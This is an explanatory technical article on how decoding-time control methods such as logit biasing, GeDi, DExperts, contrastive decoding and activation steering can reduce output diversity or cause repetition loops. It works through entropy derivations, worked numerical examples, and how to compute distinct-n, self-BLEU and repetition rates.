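# Measuring diversity loss and repetition caused by decoding-time control of language models

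## How decoding-time control works and what it can damage

Decoding-time control changes what a language model writes by adjusting the probabilities of the possible next words as the model generates text. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A developer might use it to keep a chatbot from producing insults, give a story a cheerful tone, or shorten a long chain of reasoning. The side effects can include repetitive text or nearly the same answer for every user. Unwanted changes like these, beyond the attribute the developer meant to control, are called collateral damage.

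### From scores to words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y))

Here z(x) is the logit of token x, and the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged.

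The decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, warn that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive, and that the same context always produces the same string. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. This makes the text more varied, but the vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens that together they are drawn often enough to disrupt it.

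Most systems use both temperature and nucleus sampling to make unlikely tokens less likely to be sampled. Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax, so a value below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities.

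The table applies these rules to a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, with four candidates for the word after "So long and thanks for". The last column adds 2 to the logit of "your", at temperature 1 with no truncation.

| Word | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | "your" + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
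| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |

### Reweighting the next token

That last column is already a small case of decoding-time control. The general form is

p'(x) ∝ p(x) exp(a s(x))

where s(x) is a score for each token, a is the control strength, and the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total. Since p is itself an exponential of the logits, multiplying it by exp(a s(x)) amounts to adding a·s(x) to the logit. In the table, adding 2 multiplies the weight of "your" by e², about 7.4, and the other three words shrink in proportion.

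Temperature divides the whole sum, including the control term, so the effective strength is a/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the same bias raises the probability of "your" to 0.79, although that temperature alone would have cut it to 0.07. Luo and Chen (2026) write out this exponent in *DoubtLess*, a method for shortening the reasoning of large models. With their strength of 5 and temperature of 0.6, the exponent is more than 8.

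*Length Value Model* (2026) gives a decent argument for the exponential form, deriving it for a score that predicts how much text is still to come. The derivation balances a better average score against a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the exponential formula is the unique best solution. Reweighting therefore changes the distribution as little as possible for a given average score, but this holds only for one token's distribution at a time. The calculation does not directly penalise a phrase for having appeared thirty tokens earlier, or for turning up in every other sample.

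Methods differ mainly in where s comes from.

A discriminator is a model that estimates whether text has a wanted attribute. To control decoding, it has to judge unfinished text by estimating how likely the text is to have the attribute if a given token comes next. The logarithm of that probability can serve as s. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained such a predictor on partial sequences and needed only the base model's output logits. Running an ordinary classifier on every candidate token at every step is slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, instead used a small language model that could predict text under either a wanted or an unwanted label. Comparing its two predictions using Bayes' rule gives the class probability of every candidate with only two passes through the small model. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*,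 trained a scorer to estimate a value function, which is the expected reward from continuing a given partial text.

An expert is a model tuned on wanted text, an anti-expert is a model tuned on unwanted text, and s is the difference between their logits. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments and another on toxic ones. In their example, the prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his", so subtracting its logits makes "her" less likely. A list of offensive words would miss this because "her" is not offensive. Luo and Chen avoid tuning by running one small model twice on the same text, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. They use the difference between the two runs to steer a model about fifty times larger.

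With a logit bias, s is usually a table of values fixed in advance. OpenAI's API, as described in its reference page *Create completion*, lets developers assign any token a bias from −100 to 100. Values between −1 and 1 slightly change a token's probability, while the extremes should ban the token or force it. NoWait, which Luo and Chen compared with their own method, assigns −100 to 17 words such as "wait" and "however", wherever they might occur. The method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) is more selective. At each step, it adds a constant only to the few of the model's top candidates that are most strongly associated with the target style, based on word counts.

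Restricting control to likely tokens is common. Liu and colleagues cut the base model's distribution down to its nucleus before adding the expert scores, so control can reorder plausible tokens but cannot introduce implausible ones. This helps keep the text fluent, but the same plausible token can still be chosen every time.

### Steering earlier in the network

Activation steering acts before there are any logits to adjust. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands on a hidden state, a long list of numbers representing the context so far. The intervention adds a vector to that state:

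h' = h + c v

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and c is the control strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained v by running two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtracting one prompt's hidden states at one layer from the other's. During generation, they added cv to h and let the remaining layers run as usual.

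A logit bias of 2 multiplies a token's odds against any unbiased token by 7.4 (at temperature 1), whatever the context. The effect of adding c v can't be calculated this way because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, it depends on the hidden state the vector is added to and on all the computation that follows in the remaining layers. The damage can still look familiar. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that repetition gets sharply worse once the steering strength passes a certain point.

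The two families overlap slightly. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), an early method, takes its signal from a discriminator but uses it to adjust hidden states, so it counts as an activation method.

### Two kinds of damage

Suppose a developer steers a model towards cheerful text and gives it the prompt "The new library opened on Saturday, and". One continuation, that is, one sampled piece of text that follows the prompt, might run:

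> the garden was lovely, and the café was lovely, and the café was lovely, and the café was lovely, and the café was lovely

This is within-text repetition: words or phrases recur inside a single continuation. Now suppose that the developer samples ten continuations and gets these:

- visitors loved the bright reading room and the friendly staff.
- visitors praised the sunny reading room and its friendly staff.
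- families loved the bright reading room and the helpful staff.
- everyone admired the airy reading room and the kind staff.
- guests loved the sunlit reading room and the cheerful staff.
- visitors adored the bright reading room and the welcoming staff.
- people praised the lovely reading room and the friendly staff.
- locals loved the spacious reading room and the helpful staff.
- families enjoyed the bright reading room and the patient staff.
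- readers liked the cosy reading room and the friendly staff.

Decoding-time control can reduce cross-sample diversity, the degree to which several continuations of the same prompt differ from one another, without making any single continuation repetitive. Ten continuations might each read well and contain no loops but be so similar that the problem is visible only when they are compared. Control can also cause repetition within each continuation while leaving the continuations different from one another. For example, one could get stuck on a café, another on the queue at the door, and another on the mayor's speech, with hardly a phrase in common.

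Greedy decoding can produce sameness without loops. It is deterministic, so ten runs on one problem should give the same response ten times, barring numerical noise. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if some 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive tokens) appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, QwQ-32B looped in only 4% of its responses, while OpenThinker3-1.5B, a much smaller model trained on QwQ-32B's outputs, looped in 30%.

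In Holtzman and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2, two decoding methods also differed in repetition but not in measured diversity. One was beam search, which looks for a highly probable whole sequence, and the other sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at temperature 0.7. Both scored 0.44 on Self-BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts, but about 29% of the beam-search passages ended in a loop, compared with about 9% of the sampled ones. This evidence is only rough because their Self-BLEU compares passages across a whole test set rather than several continuations of one prompt.

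A language model's responses can be very similar even without decoding-time control. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

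Researchers still disagree about how alarming that is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also pass 0.8 because they answer the same prompt. Even so, when the team collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. A low diversity score alone is therefore weak evidence that decoding-time control reduced diversity. Measuring its effect requires comparing the same model's scores on the same prompts with the control on and off.

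### The usual quality checks

Researchers who test a control method commonly report two things besides whether it worked. One is output perplexity, which measures how surprising the generated text is to a separate scoring model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens in the text, and q is the probability the scoring model gives each token given the preceding ones. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the scoring model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is usually taken to mean more fluent text. Liu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-2 XL to score text from the smaller GPT-2 Large. Turner and colleagues also report the perplexity of generated text, but in some experiments they use the term for a different quantity, which measures how well the steered model predicts existing human sentences.

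The other check is benchmark accuracy, the share of questions with known answers that the controlled model gets right. It detects some damage. Luo and Chen found that NoWait's ban on 17 words lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 contest problems by 14 percentage points. Accuracy can also fall when a model loops, since Luo and Chen count a response as wrong if it uses up its token budget before it finishes reasoning.

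Still, both checks can miss repetition and lost diversity. Perplexity is computed on one text at a time, so ten copies of a good sentence have the same average perplexity as one. Loops also get low perplexity because they are easy to predict. The greedy text that Holtzman and colleagues generated had a perplexity of 1.50, against 12.38 for human writing, even though nearly 74% of the passages were stuck in a loop. They scored the text with the same model that generated it, which probably lowered its perplexity. On a benchmark question with one right answer, ten identical correct responses all get full marks, as they should.

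Does measuring repetition and diversity in controlled text reveal damage that output perplexity and benchmark accuracy miss? And do comparable measurements exist for activation steering, whose effect on the next token is harder to predict?

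## How reweighting narrows, flattens or loops the output

Multiplying each token's probability by exp(a s(x)) can leave the model with fewer or more real choices, depending on which tokens get high scores.

### The score behind each method

In GeDi, Krause and colleagues compare a small model's predictions under two labels. Let L₊ be the probability that this model gives, under the wanted label, to the whole text up to and including the candidate token x, and let L₋ be the same quantity under the unwanted label. If the two labels start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

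P(wanted | x) = L₊^(k/t) / (L₊^(k/t) + L₋^(k/t))

Here t is the length of the text in tokens and k is a scale factor learned in training. Dividing by t keeps the evidence from accumulating as the text grows. GeDi then multiplies the base model's probability for x by P(wanted | x)^ω, so in the general formula s(x) is log P(wanted | x) and a is ω.

This score has a ceiling because a probability cannot exceed 1. With ω = 10, a token at 0.9 gains a factor of about 360 over one at 0.5, but a token at 0.99 gains only 2.6 over one at 0.9. Once every likely candidate clearly fits the wanted label, the reweighting has almost no effect.

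GeDi also filters the candidate tokens by ranking them by P(wanted | x) and keeping tokens from the top of the list until their reweighted probabilities add up to a set total. It also keeps any other token whose P(wanted | x) is above a threshold, and gives the rest zero probability. In their main experiments, Krause and colleagues chose the most probable remaining token at every step, with a penalty on repeated tokens, and varied the output by changing the prompt.

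In DExperts, with z, z⁺ and z⁻ standing for the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new distribution is

p' = softmax(z + a(z⁺ − z⁻))

Liu and colleagues set a to 2 for avoiding toxicity and to 3.2 for controlling sentiment. This score has no upper limit, so a token that the expert strongly favors keeps gaining on the others, no matter how well they all fit.

They also tested a version with no expert, for cases where only examples of unwanted text are available. The base model takes the expert's place, so z⁺ becomes z and the formula becomes

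p' = softmax((1 + a)z − a z⁻)

With a = 2, this is 3z − 2z⁻. Tripling the logits is equivalent to dividing the temperature by three, so this version sharpens the base model's distribution as well as subtracting the anti-expert. If the anti-expert gave every token the same logit, subtracting it would have no effect and only the sharpening would remain. If its logits equalled the base model's, the expression would reduce to z, with no sharpening. In practice, the amount of sharpening depends on how closely the anti-expert's logits match the base model's on ordinary text.

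Liu and colleagues found that this version lost some diversity and suggested that the contrast between the base model and the anti-expert was less effective. The algebra is compatible with that explanation, and a related method provides some direct evidence. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtracted the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large one. When they flattened the amateur's distribution towards equal probabilities, the output became repetitive.

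In the simplest case, a constant logit bias, s(x) is 1 for the chosen tokens and 0 for all others, and a is the bias. The bias moves probability between the two groups but leaves the odds within each group unchanged.

### When entropy falls and when it rises

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and a distribution in which one token is certain has an entropy of 0.

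To see how control changes entropy, write the reweighted distribution as

log p'(x) = log p(x) + a s(x) − log Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let E, Var and Cov stand for the mean, variance and covariance under the reweighted distribution p', not under the original p. The derivation needs two standard facts about distributions of this form. The derivative of log Z with respect to a is E[s], and for any quantity f(x) that does not itself depend on a,

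dE[f]/da = Cov(f, s)

Substituting log p' into the definition of entropy gives

H(p') = log Z − a E[s] − E[log p]

Now differentiate each term. The first gives E[s]. The second gives −E[s] − a Var(s), because E[s] itself changes with a. The third gives −Cov(log p, s). The two E[s] terms cancel, which leaves

dH/da = −Cov(log p, s) − a Var(s)

The same steps work for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p' from p. It equals a E[s] − log Z, so

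dKL(p' ‖ p)/da = a Var(s)

These formulas use natural logarithms, so dividing the results by 0.693 converts them to bits. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the divergence formula and the rule for dE[f]/da in an appendix. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves the entropy formula in a different setting, where reinforcement learning reweights problem-solving strategies and training time replaces a.

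The sign of the covariance term determines whether entropy rises or falls at first. The covariance is positive when control favours tokens that are already likely under the base model, and entropy then falls from the start. When control favours unlikely tokens, the covariance is negative and entropy rises at first, because probability moves from the most likely tokens to less likely ones. The variance term counteracts this rise, and its weight grows with a. Eventually almost all the probability is on the highest-scoring tokens. If there is only one of them, entropy falls to zero. If the control is a constant bias on a list of 500 cheerful words, the limit is the base model's distribution restricted to those words, which may still be quite varied.

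Since log p' differs from log p only by a s(x) and a constant, the entropy formula can also be written as −Cov(log p', s). Entropy rises as long as control favours tokens that are unlikely in the current reweighted distribution. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the approximate version of this rule for any small change in the logits.

The divergence is more predictable because its derivative is never negative for positive a. Stronger control therefore never brings the distribution closer to the original, even where entropy stays the same.

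These formulas are exact, but they describe only the distribution of the next token after a fixed text. They do not cover how control changes which texts the model reaches, or GeDi's filter, which removes tokens outright.

### A worked example

Take four candidate tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to one token's logit.

| Change | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Entropy (bits) | KL from original (bits) |
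|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Token 1, +2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Token 1, −1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.79 | 0.16 |
| Token 1, −2.1 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| Token 4, +2 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.41 |
| Token 4, +5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 3.33 |

Adding 2 to the first logit multiplies that token's weight by 7.39, from 0.50 to 3.69. The other weights still add up to 0.50, so the token's new probability is 3.69/4.19, or 0.88. Entropy falls from 1.65 bits to 0.68 because the most likely token has become even more likely. Subtracting 1 from the same logit instead makes that token less likely, and entropy rises to 1.79 bits.

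As the bias on the first token becomes more negative, entropy rises to a peak at about −0.9 and then falls. At −2.1 it is back to its starting value of 1.65 bits, to two decimal places, although the token's probability has dropped from 0.50 to 0.11. Someone who checked only the entropy would conclude that the control had no effect. Banning the token completely would leave 1.30 bits.

Entropy also changes direction as the bias on the fourth token increases. A bias of 2 makes this rare token much more likely and raises entropy to 1.89 bits. A bias of 5 makes it dominate the distribution, and entropy drops to 0.67 bits. That is almost the same entropy as in the second row, but the distribution has moved seven times as far from the original because the base model gave the token that now dominates a probability of only 5%.

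Lower entropy at each step makes separate continuations more alike. The chance that two samples have the same next token is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.37 for the original distribution and 0.78 after adding 2 to the first logit. Over five such choices in a row, the chance that the samples match every time is about 0.6% without control and 29% with it. Real choices vary from step to step, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small changes can build up.

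### Narrowing measured in a real model

In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023), Sanchez, Fan and colleagues tested a method similar to the version of DExperts without an expert, aiming to make a model follow its prompt more closely. They ran the model twice, with and without the prompt, and used the run without the prompt as the anti-expert. The formula is again (1 + a) times the log-probabilities with the prompt minus a times those without it.

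On about 33,000 examples with the model Falcon-7B, guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7 and reduced the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability. It also changed the order of some of the top tokens, so the anti-expert did more than sharpen the distribution. Lowering the temperature would have preserved the order, because it divides every logit by the same number.

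Programming tests by Sanchez and colleagues suggest that this narrowing may remove some correct solutions. A small code model tried to solve 164 problems, and they counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts passed the tests. At a temperature of 0.2, weak guidance (a = 0.1) raised the success rate on the first attempt from 11.0% to 11.8% but lowered the rate over 100 attempts from 22.0% to 20.1%. The drop is only about three problems, which would be weak evidence alone. But the team also found many problems that the unguided model solved occasionally and the guided model never solved, as one would expect if guidance had removed some of the less likely routes to a solution.

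These results confirm that this kind of control can narrow the distribution in practice. They do not show that every kind does, and the formula gives no reason to expect that they all would.

### How a constant push becomes a loop

So far the calculations have treated each step separately. A loop needs the same choice to win again and again.

Suppose that the base model gives a token a probability of 0.01 at every step, and a developer adds a bias of 5 to its logit. The bias multiplies its odds by about 148, so its probability becomes

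0.01 × 148.4 / (0.01 × 148.4 + 0.99) ≈ 0.60

The same thing happens at every later step, because a constant bias does not depend on how often the token has already appeared. With sampling, this token would make up about 60% of the text. The chance of getting it three times in a row would be 22%, compared with one in a million without the bias. Greedy decoding would choose it every time.

A real model's probabilities change with the text, which can help prevent loops. After "the garden was lovely", a second "lovely" is a poor continuation. If the base model gives it a probability of only 0.0001, the bias raises that to 0.015, which is still low. But if the earlier use of the word raises the base probability to 0.05, the same bias produces 0.89. Whether the bias causes a loop therefore depends largely on how repetition in the generated text changes the base model's probabilities.

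Several experiments show that repetition in the context tends to make language models repeat more, an effect called self-reinforcement. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and gave it texts made of one sentence repeated up to 100 times. A single earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With further copies, the average probability rose almost steadily until it reached a ceiling. It rose even for sentences made of random tokens, but faster for sentences that had a high probability to begin with.

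The average log-probability that the base model gives to the chosen token changes at the rate Cov(log p, s), by the rule for dE[f]/da. The same covariance determines whether entropy initially falls. Control that makes likely tokens even likelier therefore narrows the choice and also produces the kind of text that Xu and colleagues found most prone to self-reinforcement. This is an inference from the algebra and their experiment, since they did not apply any control while generating text.

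Xu and colleagues inserted the repeated sentences by hand, whereas *Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) looked for the same effect in text that GPT-2 XL had generated normally. It measured how often a token came back with a higher probability than before. This happened with 44% of tokens under greedy decoding, 24% when sampling from the top five tokens and 18% with nucleus sampling. For sequences of four tokens, the gap was wider, at 38%, 5% and 2%. Randomness seems to help mainly by breaking up phrases before repetition reinforces them.

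Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences and had them continue each one with greedy decoding. The text fell into a repeating cycle in 82% of cases. As the cycles continued, the probability of the repeated tokens rose and the entropy of the next-token distribution fell, so a loop gets harder to leave the longer it lasts.

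They also compared these spontaneous loops with loops they had induced by showing the model two copies of a phrase. The two kinds relied on partly different attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier tokens. Many heads each contributed a little to the spontaneous loops, whereas a few heads produced most of the repetition in the induced loops and others counteracted it. An intervention that stops one kind of loop may therefore have little effect on the other.

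The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, a 2026 study of models that listen and speak at the same time, inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often it was inserted, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues but not how it starts. Pipis and colleagues describe one way a loop can start in reasoning models. Suppose the right continuation is a new step in the argument with probability 0.7 and a restatement of a known fact with probability 0.3. If the model cannot distinguish the right new step from four wrong ones, it learns to give each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating the fact, at 0.3, is then the most likely option, and greedy decoding picks it every time the situation comes up.

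Control that sharpens the distribution shifts the output in the same direction. If DExperts is used without an expert, with a = 2 and an anti-expert that assigns equal probability to these six options, it cubes their probabilities and rescales them. This raises the chance of restating the fact from 0.30 to 0.66, even if the developer wanted only to remove insults.

Subtracting a model can also make loops less likely. Small models tend to repeat themselves more than large ones, so the small model in contrastive decoding often gives repeated text an especially high probability, and subtracting it removes some of that text's advantage. Li and colleagues checked this by scoring existing passages. The large model alone gave repetitive text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, against −3.20 for human text. After they subtracted the small model, human text scored higher, at 0.62 against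 0.21 for repetitive text.

Unlike a constant bias, the difference between an expert and an anti-expert varies with the text, so its effect on loops should depend on which of the two reinforces repetition more strongly. The difference works against a loop if the anti-expert does, and adds to the base model's own tendency to repeat if the expert does.

### What truncation prevents and what it costs

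Adding scores to every token in the vocabulary is risky because ratios between tiny probabilities can be enormous. Li and colleagues give the example of a text about Barack Obama that stops after "He was born in", where a sensible next token is "1961". The nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of about 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one. Both probabilities were negligible, but the log-probability was 10.6 higher under the large model, a bigger difference than for any sensible candidate.

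To fix this, they keep only tokens with at least one tenth of the probability of the large model's top token, and apply the contrast to those. Without this rule, the perplexity of the output rose from about 18 to 200,000, and its score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. The output was gibberish, which rarely repeats, so it got a perfect score for diversity.

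The nucleus restriction in DExperts gives similar protection. Truncating before the bias is applied often removes a token with probability 0.01, whereas truncating afterwards keeps it, because the bias has already raised its probability to 0.60 and made it the most likely token.

The drawback of truncating first is that fewer candidates remain. With K candidates, entropy cannot exceed log₂ K bits, however the control reweights them. In the four-token example, a nucleus of 0.9 removes the last token and lowers entropy from 1.65 to 1.43 bits before any control is applied. Reweighting the remaining three cannot raise it above log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Sometimes only one candidate remains, as when the model has written "unic" and is almost certain that the rest of "unicorn" comes next, and control then has no effect on that step.

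Truncation can reduce spelling errors but also make loops harder to escape. As repetition raises the probability of the next repeated token, the alternatives fall below the cut-off and truncation removes them. The model then loses the occasional unlikely token that might have ended the loop. This follows from the truncation rule and the self-reinforcement results, but they don't establish how often it happens under decoding-time control.

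Researchers have measured how truncation narrows the output of models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that are not there, and developers have used contrastive decoding to discourage this. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the method's truncation rule removes so many candidates that sampling turns largely into greedy decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule without any contrast on three models. For 60 questions, it measured the overlap in word pieces between the truncated samples and both greedy answers and ordinary samples. Even at the usual threshold of one tenth, the truncated samples were closer to the greedy answers, and the similarity increased as the threshold rose.

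Bendre and colleagues did not compare repeated samples with one another, so this is indirect evidence about diversity across samples. But if the answers all move close to the same greedy answer, they must also become close to each other.

In their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 31.2% of sampled captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. A contrastive method combined with truncation lowered this to 28.8%, but truncation alone lowered it to 23.5%, and greedy decoding to 22.8%. Researchers who compare a controlled, truncated model with an untruncated one can therefore mistake an improvement or a loss of diversity caused by truncation for an effect of the control.

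## How to compute distinct-n, self-BLEU and repetition rates

Distinct-n, self-BLEU and repetition rates need only the finished text, unlike the entropy formulas, which need the model's probabilities at every step. Researchers can therefore also apply them to models whose probabilities they cannot see. All three count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The phrase "the café was busy" contains three 2-grams, or bigrams ("the café", "café was" and "was busy"), and two 3-grams, or trigrams.

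### Distinct-n

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 because chatbots of the time were so dull. Four stock phrases, among them "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the replies from a standard model trained on film subtitles. The measure is

Dist-n = number of different n-grams / total number of words

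A higher score means more varied text. The division is there to keep long replies from getting an advantage.

The paper that first used distinct-n tested a method that closely resembles an anti-expert. While generating a reply, the method subtracts from the reply's score part of the log-probability that a language model would give it without seeing the message. Stock phrases are likely after almost any message, so they are penalized most. On the subtitle data, this reweighting increased diversity, raising distinct-2 from 0.014 to 0.066.

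Those scores look small because Li, Galley and colleagues pooled the replies to a whole test set of about 2,000 messages, where common words and phrases recur. Researchers who study decoding-time control often pool only the continuations of one prompt, commonly 25 of them, and then average over prompts. Scoring each continuation alone is also possible and detects only repetition within that text, whereas a pooled score also falls when different continuations share phrases.

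### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how much a text overlaps with one or more reference texts. Let pₙ be the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the references. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. BLEU up to length m is then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where B is a penalty that drops below 1 when the text is shorter than the reference closest to it in length.

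Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a toolkit for testing text generators, turned this into a measure of diversity. They took each generated sentence in turn, scored it with BLEU against all the other generated sentences, and averaged the results:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(s, all samples in S except s)

Here a higher score means less diversity.

### Repetition rates

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, measured repetition within a continuation as

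rep-n = 1 − number of different n-grams / number of n-grams

The repetition rate of a single text is 1 minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams. It is 0 if no n-gram recurs and approaches 1 as the text repeats itself. This is the same as 1 minus distinct-n, except that distinct-n divides by the number of words. Another measure counts how often the model's top prediction for the next token already appears among a fixed number of preceding tokens. Because people repeat words too, one version of this measure excludes cases where the repeated token was the actual next token in the reference text.

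A loop test classifies a text as either stuck in a loop or not. Holtzman and colleagues counted a text as stuck if a phrase of at least two tokens occurred three or more times in a row at its end. They looked at the first 200 tokens. This test misses phrases that recur with other words in between, but unlike rep-n, it does not depend on how early the loop began. For example, if a 200-word text ends with three consecutive occurrences of a ten-word phrase and contains no other repetition, its rep-4 is 17/197, or 0.09. If the same loop had started after the first 50 words, rep-4 would be 0.70.

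### A worked example

This example uses three small sets of continuations of the earlier prompt, "The new library opened on Saturday, and". Every continuation has eight words, so length doesn't affect the metrics yet.

The varied set:

- children ran straight to the new picture books
- the mayor gave a short speech about reading
- rain kept most people inside until the evening

The similar set:

- visitors loved the bright reading room and staff
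- visitors loved the sunny reading room and staff
- visitors loved the quiet reading room and garden

The looping set:

- the café was busy the café was busy
- people queued outside and people queued outside and
- a long speech followed a long speech followed

In the similar set, all three continuations share four bigrams: "visitors loved", "loved the", "reading room" and "room and". The endings add two more, "and staff" and "and garden", and the three adjectives add two each, for a total of 12 different bigrams. Dividing by the 24 words gives a pooled Dist-2 of 0.50. The seven bigrams within each continuation are all different, so rep-2 is 0.

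For self-BLEU with m = 2, seven of the first continuation's eight words and five of its seven bigrams also occur in one of the others, so its score is the square root of 7/8 × 5/7, or 0.79. The second gets the same score. The third matches on six words and four bigrams, which gives 0.65. The average is 0.75.

| Set | Dist-2, each alone | Dist-2, pooled | rep-2 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
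| Similar | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Looping | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 |

The similar and looping sets have different problems but the same pooled Dist-2, so reporting only that number, as many papers do, doesn't show which problem occurred. Also computing Dist-2 on each continuation separately would distinguish the two sets here, because that score drops only for the looping set.

The looping set has a self-BLEU of 0, the best possible score, because its continuations share no words. Self-BLEU is a poor detector of loops even when continuations do share words. If one continuation contains "the café was busy" twice and another contains it once, BLEU counts only one copy as a match and scores the second as if it were new text. The loop test also misses the repetition in this set because each phrase occurs only twice.

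### Why longer text scores lower

Dist-1 falls as a text gets longer, even if the writing does not change, because words such as "the" and "and" recur while new words appear less and less often. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that researchers studying children's speech noticed this in the 1940s. To test the effect, Liu, Sabour and colleagues drew sets of 2,000 sentences of a given length, some from film subtitles and some from an artificial distribution with fixed word probabilities. The score fell steeply with length in both cases. A control method that makes a model write longer text will therefore look as if it had narrowed the model's vocabulary.

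Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides the number of different words N by the number expected if all C words of the text were drawn evenly from a vocabulary of V words:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

The bracketed term is the probability that a given vocabulary word appears at least once in C draws. With V = 30,522, the size they suggest as a common standard, 20,000 words drawn uniformly at random should include about 14,700 distinct words, and 40,000 should include about 22,300. Ordinary Dist-1 would therefore fall from 0.73 to 0.56 as the text got longer, but EAD would stay at 1.

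Liu, Sabour and colleagues compared distinct-n and EAD with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. EAD had the higher rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.62 against 0.42 on everyday conversations and 0.65 against 0.62 on film subtitles. However, ten systems is a small sample, and the instructions told raters to allow for the difficulty of adding new words in longer sentences, which favours EAD because it makes the same allowance. On Twitter data, EAD still fell with length. The researchers suspect that Twitter's length limit leads people to pack more into fewer words.

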